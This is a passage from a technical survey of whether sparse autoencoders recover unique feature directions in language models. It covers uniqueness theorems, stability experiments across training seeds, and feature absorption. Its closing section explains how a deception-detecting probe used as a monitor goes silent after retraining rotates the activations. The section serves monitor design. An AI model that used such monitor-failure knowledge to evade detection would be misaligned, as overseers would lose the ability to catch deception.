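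SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and their training objective penalizes the squared error |*x* − *Dz*|². A rotation leaves this error unchanged, and a uniform scaling multiplies every error by the same factor, but a stretch gives errors in some directions more weight than errors in others. Suppose that half of the activations are (1, 0), the other half are (0, 0.8), and the dictionary has room for one entry. The best entry is (1, 0), with an average squared error of 0.32. Doubling the second coordinate turns the activations into (1, 0) and (0, 1.6), and the best entry becomes (0, 1). The dictionary drops the second feature in the original coordinates and the first feature in the stretched ones. An SAE that is too small for all the features could likewise drop different features after a stretch.

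Theorems about squared error can also depend on the coordinates. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* studies when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the error that the dictionary-learning algorithm K-SVD is designed to reduce. The analysis assumes that the true dictionary is a tight frame, like the regular pentagon. Stretching the coordinates generally breaks this assumption, though rotating them doesn't.

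### When a known dictionary gives unique codes

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some choice of nonzero weights. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, prove that a code with fewer active entries than half the spark is the unique sparsest code for its activation. The dictionary maps the difference between two different codes for the same activation to zero, so that difference must have at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. If one code has fewer than half that many active entries, the other must have more than half.

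In the pentagon, any two directions are independent and any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. A code with one active feature is unique because one is less than half the spark. Codes with two active features aren't unique. For example, features 1 and 2 at strength 0.3 each produce the same hidden vector as feature 1 at 0.79 and feature 3 at 0.49, or feature 2 at 0.79 and feature 5 at 0.49. All three codes have two active entries, so they are equally sparse.

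If a dictionary contains two opposite directions, its spark is only 2, so the theorem doesn't cover any code with an active entry. That limit is too strict when strengths must be zero or more.

Multiplying a dictionary by an invertible matrix doesn't change which sets of directions are linearly independent, so neither stretching nor rotation changes the spark. Random directions in *d* dimensions have a spark of *d* + 1 with probability one, so in 768 dimensions every code with up to 384 active entries is unique.

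Computing the spark of a particular dictionary is much harder, because it requires a search through subsets of its directions. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, is easier to compute. The spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ, but this bound can be very loose. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is about 0.19, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with up to three active entries.

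The spark also ignores how close a set of directions is to being dependent, which matters as soon as reconstruction is inexact. The restricted isometry property takes this into account. A dictionary of unit vectors has the property at level δ, for codes with at most *s* active entries, if all such codes satisfy

(1 − δ)|*z*|² ≤ |*Dz*|² ≤ (1 + δ)|*z*|².

This means the reconstruction must be about as long as the code. The "cat" and "happy" vectors from the discussion of probes have a cosine of 0.6. A code with cat at 1 and happy at −1 has squared length 2, but its reconstruction has squared length 0.8, so δ is at least 0.6.

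Suppose that two codes with at most *k* active entries each reconstruct an activation to within ε. Their difference has at most 2*k* active entries, and the dictionary maps it to a vector of length at most 2ε. If the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property for 2*k* entries with constant δ, the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.6, this bound is about 0.32. Unlike the spark, δ depends on lengths, so stretching the activation space can change it, but rotating the space cannot.

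### When the data determine the dictionary too

In an SAE, the dictionary itself is unknown. If only one feature is active at a time, Hillar and Sommer's short proof requires just one activation per feature. If two or more are active at once, each activation mixes features, so the proof has to work with planes or larger subspaces.

When exactly two features are on in each activation, the activations with "French" and "legal" on all lie in the plane spanned by those two directions, and those with "French" and "past tense" on lie in another plane. The two planes meet in the line along the French direction. Another dictionary that also uses two entries per activation must cover the same planes with pairs of its own entries, so it must have an entry along that line.

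This argument needs at least four dimensions. In three dimensions, the plane of "French" and "legal" also meets the plane of "past tense" and "plural" along a line, which could be mistaken for a feature direction even though the pairs share no feature. For *k* active features out of *m*, the spark condition requires 2*k* dimensions, or *m* if that is smaller.

The theorems differ in how much data they require and what they assume about the rival dictionary. In the table, C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *m*, and the last column covers the case of ten features with two active.

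| Theorem | Assumptions about the rival dictionary | Sufficient number of activations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | same size, meets the spark condition, and has varied codes | (*k* + 1) C(*m*, *k*) | 135 |
| Hillar and Sommer | same size, *k* active entries at most | *k* C(*m*, *k*)² | 4,050 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | same size, *k* active entries at most, small errors allowed | *m*(*k* − 1) C(*m*, *k*) + *m* | 460 |

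Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved the earliest of these results in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. Their theorem requires several activations for every possible set of *k* features, and it considers only well-behaved rival dictionaries. Hillar and Sommer removed the restrictions on the rival, but their result requires more data. They also showed that if strengths are random, 135 activations are enough in the example with probability one.

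*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) weakens the requirement that every combination occur. Under its replacement, the singleton intersection property, the active sets containing any given feature must have no other feature in common. This holds, for example, if the features are arranged in a circle and the active sets are the sets of *k* neighbours. The strengths must also vary enough that any *k* activations with the same active set are linearly independent. The error in the recovered directions then grows in proportion to the error in the data.

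Their theorem also covers a dictionary that is somewhat too large, which is useful because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Suppose 100 features are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid and the active sets are its rows and columns, so each feature belongs to two sets. With enough data, any dictionary of 105 entries that reconstructs each activation from ten entries must contain at least 95 of the true directions.

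No dataset could meet these counts for an SAE with 4,096 entries, 40 of them active, because C(*m*, *k*) is about 10⁹⁶. But the counts are only sufficient, and in Garfinkle and Hillar's small simulations, recovery became almost certain with a small fraction of that much data. The theorems show that claim B is false for ideal sparse data, but they don't establish how much real data would be enough.

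### Independence instead of sparsity

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, rather than for codes with few active entries. Klindt and colleagues list an early application that made word vectors easier to interpret. Overcomplete ICA allows more features than dimensions.

ICA fails if the strengths are Gaussian. Suppose *z* consists of *m* independent Gaussian strengths, each with variance one, and let *Q* be any rotation of the *m*-dimensional space of codes. The strengths *Q*ᵀ*z* are also independent Gaussians with variance one, and (*DQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*z*) = *Dz*, so the dictionary *DQ* fits every activation as well as *D* does. *Q* mixes the entries of the dictionary and leaves the activations unchanged, so it is not a global rotation. If the five strengths in the pentagon were independent Gaussians, the hidden vectors would form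 a round cloud, and a pentagon at any angle would fit it.

A classical result is that the activations determine the directions up to order and scale if the strengths are independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions are parallel. This holds even in the overcomplete case, though the strengths may still be ambiguous there because there are more of them than equations. A feature that is zero on most inputs is far from Gaussian, even if its strength is Gaussian whenever it is active. Rotating the codes of such features by *Q* would also destroy their sparsity.

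ICA assumes that features are independent, which fits language poorly because "Paris" and "France" tend to occur in the same texts. The sparsity theorems don't require independence, so features can be correlated as long as enough different combinations of them occur.

### Features that come together

Suppose that two features are always active together, with strengths that vary independently. Their activations fill part of a plane, and no activation contains just one of the features. If strengths may be negative, any two linearly independent directions in that plane can reconstruct the activations with two active entries, as the original pair does. If the two strengths are always equal, the activations lie on a line, and a single merged entry can reconstruct them more sparsely. Elhage and colleagues' toy model learned a merged direction of this kind from its paired features.

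A more common case in language is a specific feature that implies a general one. Whenever "dog" is active, so is "animal", which also occurs without "dog". Suppose 50 of 100 inputs mention animals, ten of those mention dogs, and every active feature has strength 1. Separate entries for "dog" and "animal" are active 60 times in total. If the sum of the two directions replaces the "dog" direction, each dog input needs only that entry, and the total falls to 50. The new dictionary is the same size, sparser, and still reconstructs every input perfectly. But its "animal" entry is inactive for every dog, so a researcher who read it as an animal detector would miss a fifth of the animals. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption.

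If the strengths of "dog" and "animal" vary independently, the two dictionaries are instead equally sparse, since both use two entries to represent a dog. This case violates the singleton intersection property, because every active set that contains "dog" also contains "animal".

A different problem is that sparsity can favour combinations of features over the features themselves. Suppose each image shows a triangle or a square, in red or blue, and every active feature has strength 1. A dictionary of two colours and two shapes uses two entries per image, while a dictionary of "red triangle", "red square", "blue triangle" and "blue square" uses one. Both have four entries and reconstruct the images perfectly, so an objective that rewards sparsity favours the second.

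Here the combinations satisfy Garfinkle and Hillar's property, since red occurs with both shapes. But all red triangles have the same activation, and the theorem needs activations spread over a plane. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently and the four directions are linearly independent, a single "red triangle" entry cannot rebuild every red triangle. By their formula, seven varied examples of each combination are then enough to rule out every other four-entry dictionary that uses at most two entries per example.

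Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE learns. With ten colours and ten shapes, separate colour and shape features need 20 entries and combinations need 100, so a dictionary of 50 entries can't hold all the combinations. A larger SAE might learn "red triangle" where a smaller one learned "red" and "triangle". The activations alone don't determine which description matches the network. If a later layer responds to red in the same way for every shape, its weights are evidence for separate entries.

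### An SAE built to be identifiable

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this theory to SAEs. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data from the same source give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the entries. Because the definition doesn't refer to true features, researchers can test it on real activations. But two SAEs could both learn "red triangle" and still meet the definition, so agreement between runs doesn't show that either has found the features the network uses. The definition also doesn't limit how large the differences between runs may be, so their size matters more than whether an SAE qualifies.

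Nelson and colleagues proved that a stable dictionary doesn't ensure stable codes, which they note was already well known in sparse coding. Their proof constructs a dictionary in which two pairs of directions span the same plane. For example, let one pair be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair at strength 1 each, and also of the second pair at strength 0.745 each. Two encoders can therefore share this dictionary and have the same reconstruction error but activate different entries. The same ambiguity occurs in the pentagon with two active features. In their abstract, they describe SAEs as theoretically "highly unstable", but they proved only that such a dictionary exists, not that training tends to produce one.

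Checking the restricted isometry property on every combination of 40 entries out of 4,096 is impossible, so they require only that an approximate version hold for the combined active entries of any two codes that occur in the data. Under this condition, they proved that if both SAEs have small enough reconstruction errors, the SAEs' dictionaries and codes approximately agree up to order and sign, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as the errors do. The theorem also assumes that each entry is the only one shared by some pair of active sets, and that the strengths in each active set vary in every direction. These two assumptions are closely related to Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions, and fixed-strength colours and shapes violate the assumption about strengths.

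After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it. The Lean proof doesn't yet cover the step that connects the new assumption to the rest of the proof.

Current SAEs have reconstruction errors far too large for the theorem to apply. By the formula in the proof, with 40 active entries and activations of length one, the error must stay below about 0.7% of the activation's length on every input, even for the best possible dictionary. In the paper's experiments on a language model, the typical error was about 40%. Whether the theory helps in practice must therefore be judged from experiments.

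Nelson and colleagues compared a standard TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* largest strengths, with three successive modifications. AbsTopK keeps the *k* largest in absolute value, so strengths may be negative. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a training penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. They trained each kind several times from different seeds on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 4,096 entries, with 40 active at a time. They paired the entries of two SAEs by cosine similarity, then divided the number of active entries the two had in common by the number active in either.

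| SAE | Squared error | Mean cosine of paired directions | Overlap of active entries | Approximate number shared, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 23 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 31 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 28 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 22 |

No version improved on TopK in both reconstruction and stability. iSAE was more stable but reconstructed slightly worse, while iSAE-ME reconstructed better but was slightly less stable. Most of the gain in stability came from allowing negative strengths, and the isometry penalty reduced it somewhat. The penalty did raise the overlap, from 0.398 for AbsTopK to 0.472 for iSAE, when a separate algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, computed the codes from the learned dictionaries. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty also helped with the SAE's own codes, and the overlap was 0.585 for iSAE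 and 0.519 for TopK.

An SAE that allows negative strengths can merge two unrelated features into one entry if they point in opposite directions, a drawback these measures don't capture. Nelson and colleagues regard opposite directions in a dictionary as wasted capacity, but the toy model of superposition stored unrelated features as opposite pairs. The four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a benchmark that tests whether single entries match known concepts, so greater stability did not visibly improve the results.

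On artificial data, where the true dictionary was 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly stable, with a mean cosine of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. TopK reached only 0.606 and 0.113, but the artificial strengths were positive or negative with equal probability, which put it at a disadvantage. The iSAE-ME result shows that an SAE can find a sparse dictionary consistently when one exists. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability on real activations comes mostly from the training process, or from dictionaries that are too small. However, there may be no fixed set of 4,096 directions that, used 40 at a time, describes those activations well, in which case better training would not be enough.

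## Two autoencoders trained on the same activations

Two SAEs trained on the same activations use the same coordinates, so a rotation of the axes cannot explain any disagreement between their dictionaries. Training several SAEs on one model therefore tests claim B more directly than comparing separately trained models does, and it has produced the strongest evidence for it.

### One set of activations, two seeds

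Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 directions and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

To compare the dictionaries, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each entry in one list with a different entry in the other to maximize the total similarity. They paired the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 directions on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were shared.

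Chance can't explain the shared entries, because an entry's best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But the rule is lenient, since its cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. It would count the pentagon and a copy turned by 36 degrees as the same dictionary, because each direction in one has a counterpart in the other with a cosine of 0.81.

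Many of the unshared entries had a recognisable meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe what activates each entry, then scored how well the description predicted the entry's activity on other text. An entry for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to word fragments, often in languages other than English.

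With seven more seeds, about 35% of an SAE's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. That share fell slowly with each added seed, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

Agreement fell when the SAEs had more directions or more active entries, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the strengths, agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier work on smaller ReLU SAEs had found that more than 90% of entries were shared between seeds on GPT-2. An earlier post by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that about 53% were shared between two TopK SAEs.

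Shared starting weights can make agreement look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match SAE directions between adjacent layers. Shared starting weights might also explain why McCann's decoders matched closely.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

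In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they can't be divided into smaller ones. Claim B concerns only uniqueness.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. It uses eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 directions, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. A direction in a larger SAE is called novel if its cosine similarity to the closest direction in a smaller SAE is below 0.7, or below 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Adding a novel direction to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error. Adding any other direction usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice, so those directions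 had to replace their counterparts.

Of the 1,536 directions in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One responded to "make sure" and had a cosine of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterpart. These results show that small dictionaries leave things out, but they are little evidence for or against claim B, because the smallest dictionary reconstructs the activations less accurately. Its squared error was 2.72, compared with 2.22 for the next size and 1.14 for the largest, and all of them used between 35 and 44 active entries.

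In the test of atomicity, a second, much smaller SAE was trained on the decoder directions of the 49,152-entry SAE as if they were activations. This second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. The "Einstein" direction split into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time.

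The parts resembled the directions that an SAE with 3,072 entries learns directly from the activations. But they accounted for only 55% of the variation among the larger SAE's directions, so "Einstein" is not just the sum of its parts. Even a perfect decomposition would not settle which description suits the network, because some later circuits might read "Einstein" and others "scientist", as in Bushnaq's animal example.

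### Which directions come back

The percentages above don't show whether the same directions fail to reappear every time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 directions, with 64 active at a time. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. For each direction in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

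Gerasimov and colleagues called a direction stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the directions were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

The stable directions carried most of the useful signal. Unstable directions were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers compared removing stable directions from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable directions still reduced explained variance only slightly and did little harm to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing the stable ones did much more damage to both.

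Stable and unstable directions also responded to different things. A language model's descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable directions and 11% of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4% of unstable directions and 32% of stable ones. A typical stable direction responded to "so as to" and similar constructions. One unstable direction responded to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of".

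As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable directions disappeared, but descriptions of the remaining ones could still score highly, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a direction belongs to the network. The result is also evidence against claim B as a general statement, because the stable half of the dictionary depends on what GPT-2 learned and not just on how SAEs train.

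The type of SAE had a large effect on the same activations:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active entries | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

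HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. JumpReLU reconstructed the activations as well as TopK with 80 active entries did and had a third as many unstable directions, though it used somewhat more entries per token.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the result briefly. It reached almost the same explained variance as an ordinary TopK SAE with far fewer unstable directions, while a dictionary made from the least common directions did much worse. If reconstruction and sparsity are the only evidence, the similar performance of the stable and ordinary dictionaries supports claim B for the unstable directions.

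### More data

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares of matching entries were:

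| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens rather than within each token. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE's directions have stabilized. The comparison can't distinguish disagreement caused by too little data from disagreement that would remain between two full-sized runs.

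These figures may overstate agreement. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the entry has the same index number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 entries, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights.

They also proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the dataset grows. But the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique up to order and that training finds it. Uniqueness is the point in dispute, so the proof isn't evidence against claim B.

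Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs and that it is attainable. With suitable architectural choices, TopK SAEs trained on language model activations reached 0.80 on their measure of average similarity between two dictionaries. Higher consistency was also associated with more similar feature descriptions.

This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, because an average can be high even when some pairs match poorly. If 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would also be 0.80. Similarly, the directions in Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs matched well on average, but the active entries often differed.

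### Unstable directions in a shared subspace

When a direction fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or described it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The subspace where one run's unstable directions were concentrated captured nearly as much of another run's unstable directions as the other run's own subspace did. A linear classifier trained to pick out the unstable directions in one run also worked about as well on another.

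These subspaces are large, however. Effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over, was about 450 to 500 for the unstable directions, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. For the stable directions, it was about 80% of the 768. A 450-dimensional subspace captures about 59% of a random direction's squared length by chance, so agreement between two such subspaces is much less surprising than agreement between two planes.

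Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to show how the instability could arise. It has 100 known feature directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread over the whole space and 20 lying in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight directions at strength 1. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although the subspaces these learned directions occupied agreed across seeds better than chance.

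Mistakes are easy in the crowded plane because many different pairs of its 20 directions have nearly the same sum, but crowding alone can't explain a match rate of 25%. Two directions count as a match if they are within 45 degrees of each other, and four directions spaced evenly around a plane are enough to put every other direction in it within 45 degrees of one of them. A rate of 25% therefore means that the learned directions point partly out of the plane or leave parts of it uncovered. Matches are less likely in larger subspaces. With 50 random directions in a ten-dimensional subspace, a given direction has only about a one-in-three chance of matching any of them.

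SAEs trained with different seeds disagreed even though the activations contained information about the true directions that the SAEs had missed. To show this, the researchers took activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable entry, subtracted the contributions of the stable entries, and grouped what remained into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own entries. The method isn't a practical tool because it requires knowing the number of hidden features.

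### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts do seem to span a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude together form a reducible feature, since they can be treated as two separate features.

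"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping similar SAE directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group represented the days of the week, arranged in a ring in calendar order. Others represented the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century.

Larger models use such rings. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues moved the activation's position on the ring to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the same intervention also worked with a plane found from SAE directions alone. The new answer's score exceeded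 the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the prompts.

The plane can be canonical even if no pair of axes in it is. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so adding two days means turning by 102.9 degrees. The matrix for that turn has the rows (−0.22, −0.97) and (0.97, −0.22). Rotating the plane's axes doesn't change these numbers, because two turns in a plane give the same result in either order. A layer that added days this way would treat every pair of perpendicular axes alike, so two SAEs could describe the plane with different pairs without either being wrong.

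Seven directions would be special after all if a later layer had one threshold neuron for each day. Suppose each day's vector has length one, and each neuron uses its day's vector as its weights, with a bias of −0.8. The Monday neuron then outputs 0.2 on Monday. On Sunday and Tuesday its weighted sum is 0.62, so it outputs zero. If the weights of all seven neurons are rotated by half a step, each neuron instead outputs 0.1 on two neighbouring days. The original directions are therefore special in the same way as the pentagon's five. A weekend neuron with weights pointing halfway between Saturday and Sunday would add an eighth special direction.

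The evidence for Mistral doesn't show which of these cases holds. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to many points inside and outside the circle, and found that the day the model ranked highest depended on the angle. But recording only the top-ranked day produces sharp borders whether or not any earlier layer applies a threshold. Measuring a later layer's full response while moving the activation around the circle in small steps would be more informative, since separate thresholds should produce flat stretches and jumps. "Very early on Monday" landed closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which favours a continuous quantity.

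The dictionary an SAE learns depends on where the activations lie on the circle. If they lie only at the seven days, seven directions aligned with the days reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active direction, while seven directions rotated by half a step leave 19% of the squared length unexplained. If times of the week filled the circle evenly, every orientation would leave about 6% unexplained, and different seeds could settle on different orientations. Their directions would still match under the 0.7 rule, because each would be within 26 degrees of one in the other dictionary. The overlap figures therefore don't reflect this ambiguity, and circles are probably not the main source of the unstable directions.

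### Rings and clusters from correlated features

A ring of activations doesn't prove that the plane containing it is the feature. Prieto and colleagues found a ring of months in a network whose features were, by construction, separate words, each with its own output. Principal component analysis of the word data for the twelve months gives a ring even without a trained network.

The arrangement also depends on how many hidden dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle. A ReLU network with fewer than six hidden dimensions placed the features on a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own axis. The same features would have looked like one two-dimensional concept in the narrowest networks and twelve separate concepts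 in the widest.

Related words formed clusters for a similar reason. The clusters were distinct with 200 hidden dimensions, faded by 800, and returned when the experimenters added weight decay. Storing each word separately and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that sum to about the number of words. Projecting the data onto its *m* main directions of variation requires a sum of only *m*, so weight decay favours projection, in which correlated words share directions.

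Crowded features also make it harder to compare dictionaries. If the twelve months lay evenly on a circle in a plane, the directions for January and February would have a cosine of 0.87, so the 0.7 rule would count one SAE's "January" as a match for another's "February".

### Why the runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the SAE loss, which are solutions that no small change improves. If they are right, better training methods should bring the runs closer together. The gains from longer training fit this explanation, as does the result from the synthetic model, where the SAEs missed directions that the activations contained. The plateau at 8% is only weak evidence against it, because training on more tokens may not move a run out of a local minimum.

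The objective itself also seems too weak to determine a single dictionary. On identical activations, the unstable share ranged from 0.3% to 11.8% depending on how the SAE enforced sparsity, so much of the instability must come from the method rather than GPT-2. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the learned features are correct. The L1 SAEs agreed most across runs even though they had the worst reconstruction, and several runs could all learn the same "animal" entry that doesn't activate on dogs. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, the dictionaries became more stable but reconstruction became substantially worse.

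The third possibility is that some features are subspaces, and looking for their individual directions is a mistake. This is plausible for some concepts, such as the days of the week. It is less plausible for GPT-2's unstable directions, which spread over hundreds of dimensions and respond mostly to pieces of spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues say their synthetic model demonstrates one possible mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises that way. One unstable entry responded to names or parts of names beginning with "Alfred", "styl", "transc" or "University", which looks more like an SAE grouping rare tokens because it has run out of entries.

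If a shortage of entries caused the instability, larger dictionaries should reduce it, but the results are mixed. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 directions. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%.

Comparing dictionaries can't show whether GPT-2's later layers respond differently to an unstable direction than to mixtures of it with other directions. SAE directions as a group passed the perturbation test in Gemma-2-9B, though less clearly than contrastive directions did. Running that test separately on stable and unstable directions would help show whether the unstable ones belong to the network or only to one autoencoder's training run.

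## Which kind of identifiability each use requires

Whether unstable directions matter depends on what a researcher wants to do. A researcher can ignore the disagreement between SAE dictionaries when looking for one steering vector for one model, but not when trying to certify that a model has no feature for deception.

"Identifiable" can mean several things, listed here from the strongest to the weakest. Each row allows changes that the row above it rules out.

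| What the evidence determines | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinates | nothing | Entry 17 carries the same signal in every copy |
| Directions up to order and scale, within one model | the numbering and length of the dictionary vectors | "French" is entry 12 in one SAE and entry 803 in another, but points the same way |
| Directions up to a common rotation or linear map, across models | one map for the whole space | A single rotation takes every feature direction in one model to its counterpart in the other |
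| Subspaces only | the directions inside each subspace | Two runs agree on the plane for days of the week but not on its axes |
| Input-output behaviour only | everything inside the network | Two models give the same next-token probabilities |

None of these standards is about what the recovered directions represent. A direction can match a property of the data, a unit of the network's computation, both or neither. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives the example of a program's loop counter. The program depends on the counter, but nothing in its input or output corresponds to it. Conversely, a probe can detect a property of the text that no later layer uses.

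### Probing and steering one model

A researcher can check a probe against labelled text, so it doesn't matter whether other weights would predict the label equally well. Smith doubts that training a supervised probe for one undesirable behaviour requires knowing how mental states such as deception correspond to a model's internals.

Steering requires a direction and its sign, in the coordinates of the stored copy. Knowing the subspace is enough to erase a concept but not to steer toward one. For example, a researcher who knew only the plane for the days of the week could erase the day by removing that plane. But if they tried to steer toward Monday by pushing along an arbitrary direction in the plane, they could get Thursday, which lies 154 degrees from Monday.

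An SAE entry makes a good probe only if it is active whenever its concept is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of feature absorption in which an entry for words that start with S is inactive on "short". It reports that supervised methods often detect and steer known concepts better than SAEs when labels are available.

### Reusing a monitor on a retrained model

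Suppose a company uses the probe (1, 0) to detect deception and raises an alarm when the reading exceeds 0.5. It then retrains the model from new random weights, and the new activations happen to be the old ones rotated by 90 degrees. Deceptive text that used to produce (1, 0) now produces (0, 1), so the probe reads zero and the alarm stays silent, just as it would if the model were behaving well.

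Reusing the probe therefore requires feature directions that match up to a common map, and an estimate of that map. If the map *M* is not a rotation, it converts steering vectors but not probes, as with the "cat" and "happy" vectors. For example, the probe (1, 1) gives a reading of zero on the harmless activation (1, −1). If the new model doubles the first coordinate, the activation becomes (2, −1). Applying *M* to the probe gives (2, 1) and a reading of 3, which is a false alarm. The correct conversion, *M*⁻ᵀ, gives (0.5, 1) and a reading of zero.

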